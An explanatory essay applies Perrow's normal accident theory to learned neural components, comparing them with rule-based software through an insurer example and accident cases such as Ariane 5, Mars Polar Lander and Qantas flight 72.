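# Do learned neural components make unexpected interactions more likely than conventional software does?

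## What interactive complexity is and what the claim says

Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the term in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which tried to explain why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people protect them with backups and alarms. His cases included nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and chemical works. Engineers have since begun to replace hand-written rules with trained neural networks. The question is whether this raises interactive complexity, lowers it or makes no difference.

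Perrow drew the idea from an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the accident in *Three Mile Island Accident* (2022). At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators failed. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open when it should have closed, and cooling water escaped as steam while an indicator in the control room showed that the valve was closed. As Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the indicator registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators judged it from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer. Because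 the pressurizer was filling up, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and more than half of it melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and held that the staff would have easily handled any one of them on its own.

### Perrow's two axes

Interactions are linear when each part affects the next in an expected sequence. In Perrow's example of an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. Interactions are complex when parts also affect each other outside that sequence. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm an earlier or later one, so a fault in the step supplying the heat can show up where nobody is looking for it. Even in a system with a great many parts, unanticipated interactions are unlikely if the parts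 connect linearly.

Coupling is separate from interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, their order cannot change, and a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. A loosely coupled system has buffers and substitutes and can tolerate delays. Perrow used a dam and a university to show that a system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when one part fails others follow, and people can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Unexpected interactions are common there and even welcome, but somebody can stand in for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision.

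In 1981 Perrow himself still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. By *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he distinguished them, using interactive complexity to explain why failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling to explain the cascade that follows. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, hold that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity. It may well tend to, but the dam is an exception.

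Separating coupling from interactions is useful for neural networks because the claim about learned components concerns interactions, while coupling depends largely on how people deploy a component. If a bank lets a program move money the instant it produces an answer, the coupling is tight, and it is just as tight whether the program consists of rules or of a network. The bank can loosen it by adding a delay or a human check. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) proposes such a check for a self-driving car with a language model attached, in the form of a screen on which the user has to confirm each operation.

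Perrow also distinguished two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one part fails and the consequences follow a path the designers had anticipated, even if they could not block it. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody had anticipated. Perrow also called this a "normal accident", using "normal" to mean inherent in the system rather than frequent. Component failure accidents are far more common. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because he judged that the people in charge had made large, avoidable mistakes. Even a severe disaster is therefore not in itself evidence of interactive complexity.

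Dulac and colleagues correct Perrow's account, which was about failures, by pointing out that parts can also interact unsafely when none of them has failed. This matters a good deal for software, because code does not jam or wear out. Two programs can each do what their programmers intended and still produce a bad result together. A usable definition of a system accident therefore has to cover unanticipated combinations of behaviours as well as of failures.

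The word "anticipated" is harder to apply. In November 1977, sixteen months before Three Mile Island, the regulator received a memo from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority that very closely described how the accident would unfold. Two months before that, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency cooling water in similar circumstances. Perrow reports both episodes but still calls the accident unforeseeable, because warnings can be distinguished from noise only afterwards. Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactor, took the opposite view. It said that one valve had failed, that the plant had planned means of dealing with that, and that the operators had not followed procedure. Perrow is more convincing on the number of failures, since he lists several other pieces of faulty equipment. But his own evidence shows that an engineer elsewhere can foresee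 an interaction that baffles the people in the control room. Whether an accident counts as a system accident therefore depends partly on whose expectations we consider, and the same difficulty will arise with software.

### Rules, training and prompts

To illustrate the software terms, suppose an insurer wants a program that reads claims and passes four fields to a payment rule: the policy number, the date of the loss, its cause and the amount. The rule pays at once if the policy was in force on that date, the policy covers that cause, and the amount is under €1,000. All other claims go to a clerk.

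The insurer could build the reading part as conventional software, in which people write the behaviour down as explicit rules. A programmer would write something like: find the label "Date of loss", take what stands after it, and reject the form if that is not a date. Or the insurer could use a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. This is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write f_θ(x) for the network's output on an input x when its parameters have the values θ. Training needs n example inputs x_i with their right answers y_i, and a loss function ℓ that scores how far an output lies from the right answer. The aim is to find parameters that make the average loss small:

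L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

At each step, an algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss slightly, and it repeats this a very large number of times. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which Bianchi and colleagues cite as a sign of how complex these systems are. Nobody writes a rule about dates. If the trained network behaves as though it had one, that rule is somewhere in the parameters, and a programmer cannot simply open the file and read it.

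A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of existing text to predict how each passage continues, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. Our insurer would probably take an already trained model and write a prompt, which is the text the model receives as input. The prompt would contain a request for the four fields, followed by the claim. It would replace some of the code used in conventional software. A programming language defines what a line of code means, but nothing comparable determines how a model will respond to a sentence.

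A specification defines which outputs are correct for which inputs. The payment rule is more or less its own specification, but the reading part has none. Suppose a pipe began to leak in March and the tenant noticed in May. Either could be the date of the loss. A programmer who writes rules has to choose one, perhaps without noticing. If the insurer trains a network, the choice depends on how people happened to label the examples. If it uses a ready-made model, the choice depends on training data the insurer has never seen, unless the prompt specifies which date to use.

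A module is a part that people can understand, test and replace through its interface alone, meaning its inputs and outputs. If the reading part is a module, the insurer can swap in another version without changing the payment rule. Perrow favored modular design, arguing that it makes complexity less interactive and coupling less tight, and that it lets people test parts independently instead of having to test the whole system. Whether learned components make unexpected interactions more likely therefore depends a good deal on whether they can be modules in this sense, or are only drawn as separate parts in the system diagram.

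The usual check on a learned component is an in-distribution test, which uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. The insurer keeps, say, 1,000 of last year's claims out of the training, runs the finished component on them and counts the right answers. A score of 98 percent is good evidence about claims that resemble last year's, but much weaker evidence about a redesigned form or a sudden wave of hail damage. The percentage also doesn't show whether the 20 misread claims are harmless or whether the errors all push the amount below the €1,000 limit. Conventional software has a version of this problem. According to a HuffPost article that applies Perrow to software, component tests and full integration tests mostly exercise a system's linear interactions.

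### Three readings of the claim

The claim that learned components make unexpected interactions more likely is ambiguous, partly because Perrow's concept of interactive complexity is itself ambiguous. Dulac and colleagues define interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions that lead to events people either cannot see or cannot immediately comprehend. That definition covers both how many such interactions a system allows and how well people can understand them.

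On the first reading, the claim is that a learned component creates more unplanned interactions, meaning more routes by which a change in one place alters behaviour in another. Suppose the insurer adds a line to the prompt asking for a one-sentence summary of each claim. The language model might then return a different date for some claims, even though the request for dates hasn't changed. In the rule-based version, the summary would normally be separate code and wouldn't affect the date rule. But the rule-based version has unplanned interactions too. Suppose a customer writes the amount as "1.200", meaning twelve hundred. The program reads the dot as a decimal point, and the payment rule immediately pays out €1.20 instead of leaving the claim to a clerk. Establishing the first reading therefore requires comparing how many such routes each version has, and one striking example from the learned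 version is not enough.

The second reading is about people's grasp of the interactions and leaves their number open. Both versions of the program might mistake the date on a repair invoice for the date of the loss. If the damage happened before the policy began and the repair came after, the payment rule will then pay for a loss that the policy never covered. In the rule-based version a programmer can trace the wrong date to a line of code, see which other claims that line affects, and change it. With the language model there is no such line. She can vary the claim and the prompt, watch what happens and form a guess. The interaction between the two parts is the same in both cases, and what differs is how hard it is to foresee beforehand or diagnose afterwards. (This advantage of rules is a matter of degree. Four hundred rules by colleagues who have since left the company can be pretty opaque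 as well.)

Bianchi and colleagues describe a real case from machine translation. Early systems worked in separate steps, such as tagging parts of speech, transferring words and generating the right word forms, and each step had checks that could flag a problem before it spread. Newer systems do the whole job in one neural network without those checks, and their output is, according to Bianchi and colleagues, inscrutable. They present this as a matter of complexity. The example supports the second reading much better than the first. Errors are harder to catch and locate without the checks, but there are not necessarily more interactions, because merging the steps also removes the interfaces at which one step could mishandle another's output. Bianchi and colleagues measure neither quantity in their essay, which is a viewpoint piece. Their example does show that the two readings could have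 opposite answers, because replacing a chain of programs with one network might leave fewer unplanned interactions but make each one harder to understand.

On the third reading, either claim is relative to the work the component does. This matters because neural networks often do tasks that no rule-based program could do. The insurer's rules can read the insurer's own form, while the language model can also read a rambling letter or an email in another language. If surprises become more frequent after the switch, the reason may be that the program now handles claims that used to go to a clerk. Perrow accepted that some processes need highly complex interactions to work at all. Dulac and colleagues are more hopeful, thinking that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They are surely right about printed forms, but for letters the realistic alternative to the model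 is a person, who also makes mistakes such as misreading dates.

Made-up numbers show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose the rule-based version handles 10,000 forms a year, and in 5 cases an unplanned interaction leads to a wrong payment. The language model handles the same 10,000 forms, also with 5 such cases, plus 30,000 letters with another 40. The total rises ninefold, from 5 to 45, while the rate per claim slightly more than doubles, from 0.5 to about 1.1 per thousand. On the forms, the number of wrong payments is the same. Only this last comparison isolates the effect of replacing rules with a network, because the forms are the only work both versions do. The total still matters to the insurer, which has to correct every wrong payment.

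## Interaction accidents in conventional automation

Unexpected interactions caused accidents long before engineers used neural networks in working systems, so any claim that learned components make such interactions more likely needs a baseline from conventional software. Three accidents help supply that baseline. In each, official investigators worked out which parts had behaved as designed and which assumption about how the parts would interact had failed.

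### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the inertial reference system. This unit has its own computer, measures the rocket's orientation and movement, and sends the measurements to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one running as a backup. They had identical hardware and software, and the software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

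Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. Its results were meaningless after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this meant that if someone stopped the countdown in its last seconds, the launch team could resume it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

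The alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and after about 37 seconds the number became too large. The conversion caused an error in the backup unit, whose computer then shut down, as its specification required after any error of this type. The active unit was running the same code and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight measurements and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, air pressure tore it apart, and the self-destruct system triggered correctly.

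Most of the parts in this sequence did what their designers intended. Even the unprotected conversion was a deliberate choice. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They believed the other three either could not grow too large or had a wide safety margin. For the variable in this conversion, that was true on Ariane 4's flight path but not on Ariane 5's. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no flight-path requirement to check the belief against.

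The shutdown rule rested on another assumption, that errors come from random hardware faults. If one computer breaks, it makes sense to turn it off and use the other. But both computers had the same design error, so the backup was no help. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several parts fail at once because of a shared cause.

A test of the unit alone could have exposed the fault, but only if the tester knew how the rest of the rocket would behave. The supplier had tested the unit for environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would produce, but nobody had run it through Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have revealed the problem. Full simulations of the flight could also have exposed it, but the engineers used software models in place of both units. They had planned to include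 the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified.

Investigators diagnosed the failure quickly. The European Space Agency's *Flight 501 failure first information* already pointed to the rocket's electrical and software system. The board began work on June 13 and reported on July 19, about six weeks after the explosion. By then it had evidence from both units, which searchers had recovered from the debris, and simulations had reproduced the shutdown.

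### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999. It stopped transmitting on schedule before entering the atmosphere, sent no data during its descent, and never made contact again. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) therefore concludes only that the lander was probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early.

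Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row indicated contact, it set a variable for that leg to "true". It could not act on that variable until the radar showed an altitude of 40 meters.

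The lander's legs unfolded at about 1,500 meters, and the jolt could make the sensors briefly signal contact. In ground tests, these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, a signal shorter than 10 never does, and anything in between depends on timing. Once the variable was "true", no code reset it. At 40 meters the software checked for stuck sensors, but by then the jolt was over, so the sensors correctly read "no contact" and passed. The software would then have combined the old "true" with the passed check and stopped the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second instead of the planned 2.4.

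This can happen without anything breaking. Engineers knew about the false signals, and the system requirements included a rule intended to deal with them: the software should not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. That rule was missing from the separate software requirements, which did include a rule to start reading the sensors well before landing. The early readings were meant to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes had caused problems on other missions, but they also helped create this new interaction.

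Since the sentence was missing from the software requirements, testing the software against those requirements could not reveal the fault. The programmers did test what would happen if a sensor was permanently on. The software correctly ignored the sensor, which gave them some confidence in the software. A combined test of the legs and the software in June 1998 came closer to revealing the fault. Technicians unfolded the legs while the touchdown software was running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. After correcting the wiring, the technicians pushed on the footpads by hand and the software registered contact, but they did not unfold the legs again.

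People had several chances to connect the false signals with the touchdown code. A test on June 16, 1997, showed the signals, but programmers did not consider them when they reviewed the code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. As at Three Mile Island, someone had foreseen the event, but the warning had no effect.

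The fault came to light by chance. While testing a lander meant for 2001, an engineer pressed too early on the button that simulated touchdown, then released it. To his surprise, the engines later cut out prematurely. The contractor had a presentation on the code problem ready eight weeks after the loss, and the board reported on March 22, 2000. The fix was a single line of code that reset the variable.

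In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), called the evidence compelling but noted that no flight data corroborated it and that other causes remained possible. The tests leave little doubt that the software contained a fatal interaction. This interaction very likely destroyed the lander, though that is less certain.

### Qantas flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched its nose down without any command from the pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. Unlike in the two space accidents, one of the parts malfunctioned. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the sequence of events.

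The aircraft had three units that measured quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers compared the three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers switched to a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against an isolated false reading, but if a second one came 1.2 seconds after the first, the remembered value had just expired and the computers could use the false one.

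On this flight, the first unit began to send bursts of false values. It had probably mislabeled many of them, so that a value for another quantity could arrive as an angle of attack. It sent the false airspeed and angle-of-attack values as valid data, with no fault message. Two minutes later, some of these values arrived at the spacing that the flight computers' rule could not handle, and the computers pushed the nose down. The computers were following their rule, and the other two measuring units were working normally. The designers had not fully considered what frequent false values from a single unit would do.

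Testers could have found the weakness by feeding the flight computers alone two false values 1.2 seconds apart. But neither Airbus nor the measuring unit's manufacturer knew that the unit could produce such bursts, so testers had no particular reason to try that spacing. Reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development in 1991 and 1992 did not reveal the weakness. The measuring unit had built-in tests for almost every problem its designers could think of, but none for the fault that produced the bursts.

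The ATSB linked two of the false readings to the two drops in a preliminary report just over five weeks after the accident. Its final report took more than three years and still explained only part of the accident. Investigators understood the rule in the flight computers, which Airbus redesigned, but they never established exactly why the measuring unit mixed up its data. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there was not enough evidence to tell.

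### Features that work separately

The same kind of problem occurs in more ordinary software. In the 1990s, engineers adding services to existing telephone lines found that some of the services clashed. Software engineers call this feature interaction, meaning unexpected behaviour that appears when people combine separately developed functions. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the classic example of call waiting and call forwarding. Call waiting alerts someone who is already on the phone to a second call. Call forwarding can send that second call to another number because the line is busy. If a customer has both services, two programs respond to the same event in incompatible ways. Each program may work correctly for a customer who has only one of the services, but there is no rule for which takes precedence when a customer has both.

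Their second example comes from WordPress, a blogging program that people can extend with add-ons called plugins. One plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with weather information. Another replaces ":]", which is also the last two characters of "[:weather:]", with a smiley face. If the weather plugin runs first, the weather information appears correctly. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of "[:weather:]", so the weather plugin no longer finds its text and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiley.

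Kästner and colleagues explain why it is hard to prevent this problem by writing better specifications for the plugins. If each specification assumes that its plugin receives the original blog post, nobody can use the two plugins together, because the second always receives the first one's output. If a specification allows for any change that any other plugin might have made, it can no longer guarantee anything useful about the author's post. A programmer who knew about both plugins could set the order in which they run, but there are so many plugins that it is hard to know about them all.

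A system with n features has n(n−1)/2 pairs of features and, if each feature can be on or off, 2^n combinations. Ten features give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. Fifty give 1,225 pairs and about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. At one second per test, testing all the pairs of fifty features would take about 20 minutes, while testing all the combinations would take more than 35 million years. Where order matters, as it does for the plugins, there are even more cases.

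These are numbers of possible interactions, and most of them are harmless. A plugin that resizes photographs will never interact with one that draws smileys. Testing every pair would catch many harmful ones, including the call-forwarding clash and, if the testers tried both orders, the weather plugin problem. It might even have caught the problem on Mars Polar Lander, which involved only the unfolding of the legs and the touchdown software. But testers first have to list the right things to pair. The unfolding of a leg is not a software feature, and it affected the software only because the leg shook.

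Kästner and colleagues describe a similar case in a house with a heater, a ceiling fan and automatic windows, each with its own controller. The fan can push warm air from the heater towards an open window even if the controllers never exchange data, so a diagram of the connections between the programs would not show this interaction. To specify each controller's effect on the room temperature completely, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house, how air moves through it and what the other controllers are doing.

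Some systems are much easier to divide up. Kästner and colleagues introduce the difficulties of combining learned models by contrasting them with a tax program, in which one part computes income, the next computes deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each step has a correct answer. If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the fault is in the part that computed the income, and correcting it can't make a correct return wrong. Conventional software ranges from tax programs, which have few unexpected interactions, to the software in houses and spacecraft, which has many, so a comparison with learned components depends heavily on which end of the range the example comes from.

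### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, the system-safety specialist who with Dulac and Marais corrected Perrow's focus on failures, traces many software accidents to wrong or incomplete requirements. Mars Polar Lander is a particularly clear case, if the probable cause is correct. Engineers already knew that the sensors could react to a jolt the way they did, but the requirements the programmers received, which the program met, did not tell them to account for it.

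Ariane 5 fits her account fairly well. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the supplier had only followed its specification in designing the processor to stop, and that the shutdown had switched off two healthy units. But the board also attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the software, and one could reasonably call a program with a design error a failed component. Whether the program failed depends on whether it is judged against its written specification, which it met, or against what the rocket needed.

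How an accident is classified affects what engineers should do. More reliable parts and more backups help if accidents come from parts that break. Ariane 5 had a second copy of its reference unit, but it was useless because both units had the same design error. The board therefore recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values, and check those assumptions against the limits of the equipment. It also recommended including the flight path in the specifications and test requirements.

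Both kinds of explanation apply to Qantas flight 72. The measuring unit malfunctioned, which is a component failure. The flight computers didn't malfunction, but their rule turned the bad data into a sudden dive. Leveson's argument still applies when a component fails, because Leveson's claim is only that looking for the broken part is often not enough. Here, looking only for the broken part would have left the rule in place.

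### What accident reports can establish

One well-investigated accident is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. The Ariane 5 accident showed that disastrous interactions can happen despite explicit rules, extensive reviews and a backup computer. To estimate how often they happen, we would also need to know how many systems could have failed in the same way, and how many did.

Accident reports are a selective record because they leave out faults that engineers caught and faults that were never triggered. According to the board, the Ariane project's reviews had successfully dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures, and the explosion revealed one they had missed. The unprotected conversion had also flown on Ariane 4 without causing an accident, so no one had a reason to appoint an inquiry. The same caution applies to reports of incidents involving learned components.

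Unusually, the ATSB gave exposure figures for Qantas flight 72. The weakness in the flight computers had affected an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The malfunction in the measuring unit had occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, or about once every 43 million hours. The aircraft did not dive in two of those three cases, one of which involved the same unit on the same aircraft two years before the accident.

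Even so, a rate based on one event is very imprecise. If such dives happen independently and at a constant rate, one event in 28 million hours gives a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate of about one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million. This rate also covers only a single fault that investigators already know about. It does not measure how many other unplanned interactions the flight software contains, let alone how many a neural network doing the same job would have.

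The reports are more informative about how well people can understand an interaction after it has happened. In all three cases, investigators traced the software's part to a particular rule: an unprotected conversion, a variable that was never reset, and a remembered value that expired after 1.2 seconds. Engineers could then change the rule and work out what the change would do. This supports the view that conventional software is comparatively easy to diagnose, but it is much weaker evidence that its interactions are easy to foresee. Reviewers had access to the lander's code for more than two years before the landing, but people discovered what it did only after an engineer made a mistake with a button.

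## The theoretical case for more unexpected interactions

Several researchers have argued that learned components make disastrous interactions more likely than they already are in conventional software, mostly by comparing AI with Perrow's description of complex systems. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) argues that AI systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents, because many are opaque, many are tightly coupled and fast, and the people who run them have other goals besides safety. He considers it plausible that many AI applications are even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

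Maas has no accident counts to compare, so his conclusion depends on how well Perrow's description fits AI. Perrow's signs of a complex system include parts that serve several functions at once, feedback loops, multiple controls that affect one another, and indirect information about the process and limited understanding of it. Conventional software can have all of these, so the argument holds only if replacing rules with a network adds to them.

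One of Maas's reasons does not show this. He cites estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean 150 to 500 errors in a program of 10,000 lines. But those estimates are about code that people write, and a rule-based program may need far more of it than a program that runs a network. If anything, the estimate counts against the rules. (A network can of course have faults that aren't in any line of code.)

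### Testing Perrow's signs

In Perrow's account, a common-mode connection is a part that serves several others, so its failure affects all of them. Maas says that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, biased training data, a deliberately misleading input or a virus. This applies Perrow's term to a different problem, the difficulty of diagnosing an error, which would exist even if the four causes had nothing in common.

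There is a better argument for the same conclusion. In the insurer's network, the same parameters θ help to produce the date, the cause and the amount. Suppose the insurer retrains the network to correct one misread claim, which changes the parameters by a small amount Δθ. For any other claim x′, a numerical output such as the amount then changes by approximately

f_{θ+Δθ}(x′) − f_θ(x′) ≈ ∇_θ f_θ(x′) · Δθ

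The gradient ∇_θ f_θ(x′) lists how sensitive that output is to each parameter. The right-hand side is zero only if the changed parameters don't affect this output or their effects cancel out, and ordinary training ensures neither. This side effect is often useful, because it lets a network use what it learns from one form to read another. But it also means that correcting how the network reads dates can change how it reads amounts. Conventional rules can share code too, but programmers can usually look up which ones do. Shared parameters are therefore a reason to expect more routes for unplanned interactions, though the formula doesn't determine how large or harmful the changes are.

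Feedback loops can also make unexpected interactions more likely if the component keeps learning while it operates. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe a problem that engineers called "bursting" in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings from incoming data. A controller could work well for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again. These controllers weren't neural networks, but they were learned components in a broad sense.

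As a simplified example, suppose a controller keeps a tank of water 10 degrees warmer than the room. Let y be the temperature difference and u the heating power. Each hour, the next value of y is a·y + b·u, where a is 0.5 and b is 1. The controller has to estimate a and b from its readings. As long as nothing disturbs the tank, every reading is the same, with y at 10 and u at 5, so the controller can learn only that 10a + 5b = 10. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. Small measurement errors can push the estimates from the first pair towards the second without anyone noticing.

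Then something warms the tank by one degree. With the right estimates, the controller would set the power to 4.5 and the temperature difference would return to 10. With the wrong ones, it sets the power to 0.5 and the difference drops to 6. It then sets the power to 23, and the difference jumps to 26. These swings finally give the controller readings varied enough to recover the true values of a and b, and the temperature settles.

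This is close to what Perrow meant, because nothing has broken and an operator who had watched the tank work normally for months would be baffled. Williams and Yampolskiy add that designers could not have predicted the problem, because it occurs only when the controller runs the real plant. A controller with fixed settings would not have this problem, but a network whose parameters stay fixed after training can't drift in this way either. Such a network can still be part of a feedback loop, but so can a rule, as the house with the heater and the ceiling fan shows.

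The link between learned components and multiple controls is less direct. Maas points out that safety measures can cause accidents, because monitoring software and automatic fail-safes add parts that can fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody expected. This is equally true of conventional software, but people may feel they need more safety measures around a part they can't check. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, observe that AI developers delegate safety to filters, prompts and additional models that act as guards. If our insurer adds a filter for odd dates, a second model to compare answers and a monitor that stops payments when the two models disagree, it goes from one part to four, with six pairs that might interact.

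Some proposed remedies would add more ways for components to interact. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, draws on studies of organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and power grids. He attributes their record to habits such as studying near misses and letting anyone halt operations. He also recommends that AI systems watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to stop operations when they detect either. This might well prevent accidents, but it would also add another control and another feedback loop, and a false detection could halt a process at a bad moment.

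Indirect information and limited understanding are the features that apply most clearly to learned components. A language model's answer can be as indirect as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. If a model reading an insurance claim returns "May 12", the insurer sees the date but not whether it came from the claim form or a repair invoice. A rule-based program also returns only a date, but a programmer can make it record which line of the form it used.

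If the insurer asked the model for an explanation, the explanation might be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments on split-brain patients, in whom the left hemisphere confidently gives false reasons for what the right hemisphere did. They also note that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. Explanations can still help on balance. They also describe a simulated household robot with a module that explained its failures with about 90 percent accuracy, and inexperienced users became better at correcting those failures.

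Maas argues that opacity may also keep operators from learning from near misses, because they don't know what one looks like. He overstates his case when he says that nobody can formally prove how a network will behave. If the last step of a network limits its output to the range from 0 to 1, it is easy to prove that the output will never be 2. Proving that the network always finds the date of the loss is much harder, partly because nobody has defined that date for every possible claim.

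### Opacity, errors and size

Whether we understand a part and whether it interacts in unexpected ways are separate questions, although limited understanding was one of Perrow's signs. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes systems that individually fail in ways that are harder to understand from new failures that arise because systems interact. The WordPress plugins clash even though they are perfectly transparent. A completely opaque network has few ways to affect anything else if its only output is a "yes" or "no" on a clerk's screen.

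Opacity can nonetheless contribute to bad interactions. Engineers who don't know how a part will respond to unusual inputs can't tell the people building the next part what to prepare for. The designers of the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 did not know that a measuring unit could send bursts of false values. With a learned component, this kind of ignorance is normal. I expect it to matter most where the next part is a strict rule that acts immediately, like the insurer's payment rule.

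Frequent errors are also different from unexpected interactions. Dietterich reports that police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but also got 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were false. This was a familiar kind of failure, though, and Dietterich thinks the police could handle it by having people check every alarm. He is far more worried about the same technology in an officer's body camera during an armed confrontation, when there is no time to check. The network's errors might be no more mysterious there, and the main difference is that the coupling is tighter.

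Part of the literature on AI accidents is about models failing on unfamiliar inputs. Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2021 workshop paper by Chan, who also applied normal accident theory to AI, as saying that models may do badly on data unlike their training data and cause harm in real-world use. According to the trade publication OODA Loop, researchers at the think tank CSET similarly define failures of robustness as malfunctions caused by abnormal or unexpected inputs. A model that fails on a new kind of input is a failed component. For a system accident to occur, that failure must also combine with something else in a way nobody had anticipated.

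The number of parameters, which Bianchi and colleagues also treat as a sign of complexity, is even weaker evidence, because we can roughly double a simple network's parameters without changing what it does. In a network with one layer of units between its inputs and its output, each unit calculates a number and passes it on with a certain weight. If we copy every unit and halve all the weights on the way to the output, each pair of units contributes exactly what the single unit did before. The output is then the same for every possible input, and whatever connects to the network behaves as it did before, so the network's interactive complexity cannot have doubled.

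### One network in place of many modules

Bianchi and colleagues' example of machine translation raises a more difficult objection, because replacing a chain of programs with one network removed the handovers between programs as well as the checks. If a programmer improved the labels that one program in the chain attached to words, the next program might fail because it relied on the old labels. A single network can't fail this way, although retraining it can change any of its translations.

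Kroll and colleagues reply that counting a large model as a single component is misleading. They argue that this may appear to reduce the interactions, but the model collapses a vast array of components, inputs and human decisions into one. I think they are right to warn against counting boxes in a diagram. But the interactions inside the model aren't necessarily as numerous or as dangerous as the ones they replaced. The parts of a network learn together, whereas the programs in a chain may come from teams that never talk to each other.

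The disagreement is partly about where one part ends and another begins. Perrow recognized this problem, and Williams and Yampolskiy quote his remark that one could argue about such dividing lines "interminably". He reserved the word "accident" for substantial damage to a subsystem or the whole system, and called damage to a part or unit an "incident". Bianchi and colleagues mention a translation system that turned "Good morning" into "Attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. This looks like a system accident only if each layer of the translation network counts as a part, so that many parts interacted badly and none of them broke. If the whole network is one part, then that part failed.

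Bianchi and colleagues also concede that AI models were not tightly coupled when they wrote, because few systems connected one model to another. This is not entirely consistent with their claim that many language applications are chains of models that pass on each other's errors. They also describe voice assistants as tightly coupled to services such as credit cards, a connection that let children order toys without their parents realizing. But their prediction that a normal accident is only a matter of time relies heavily on models becoming more connected.

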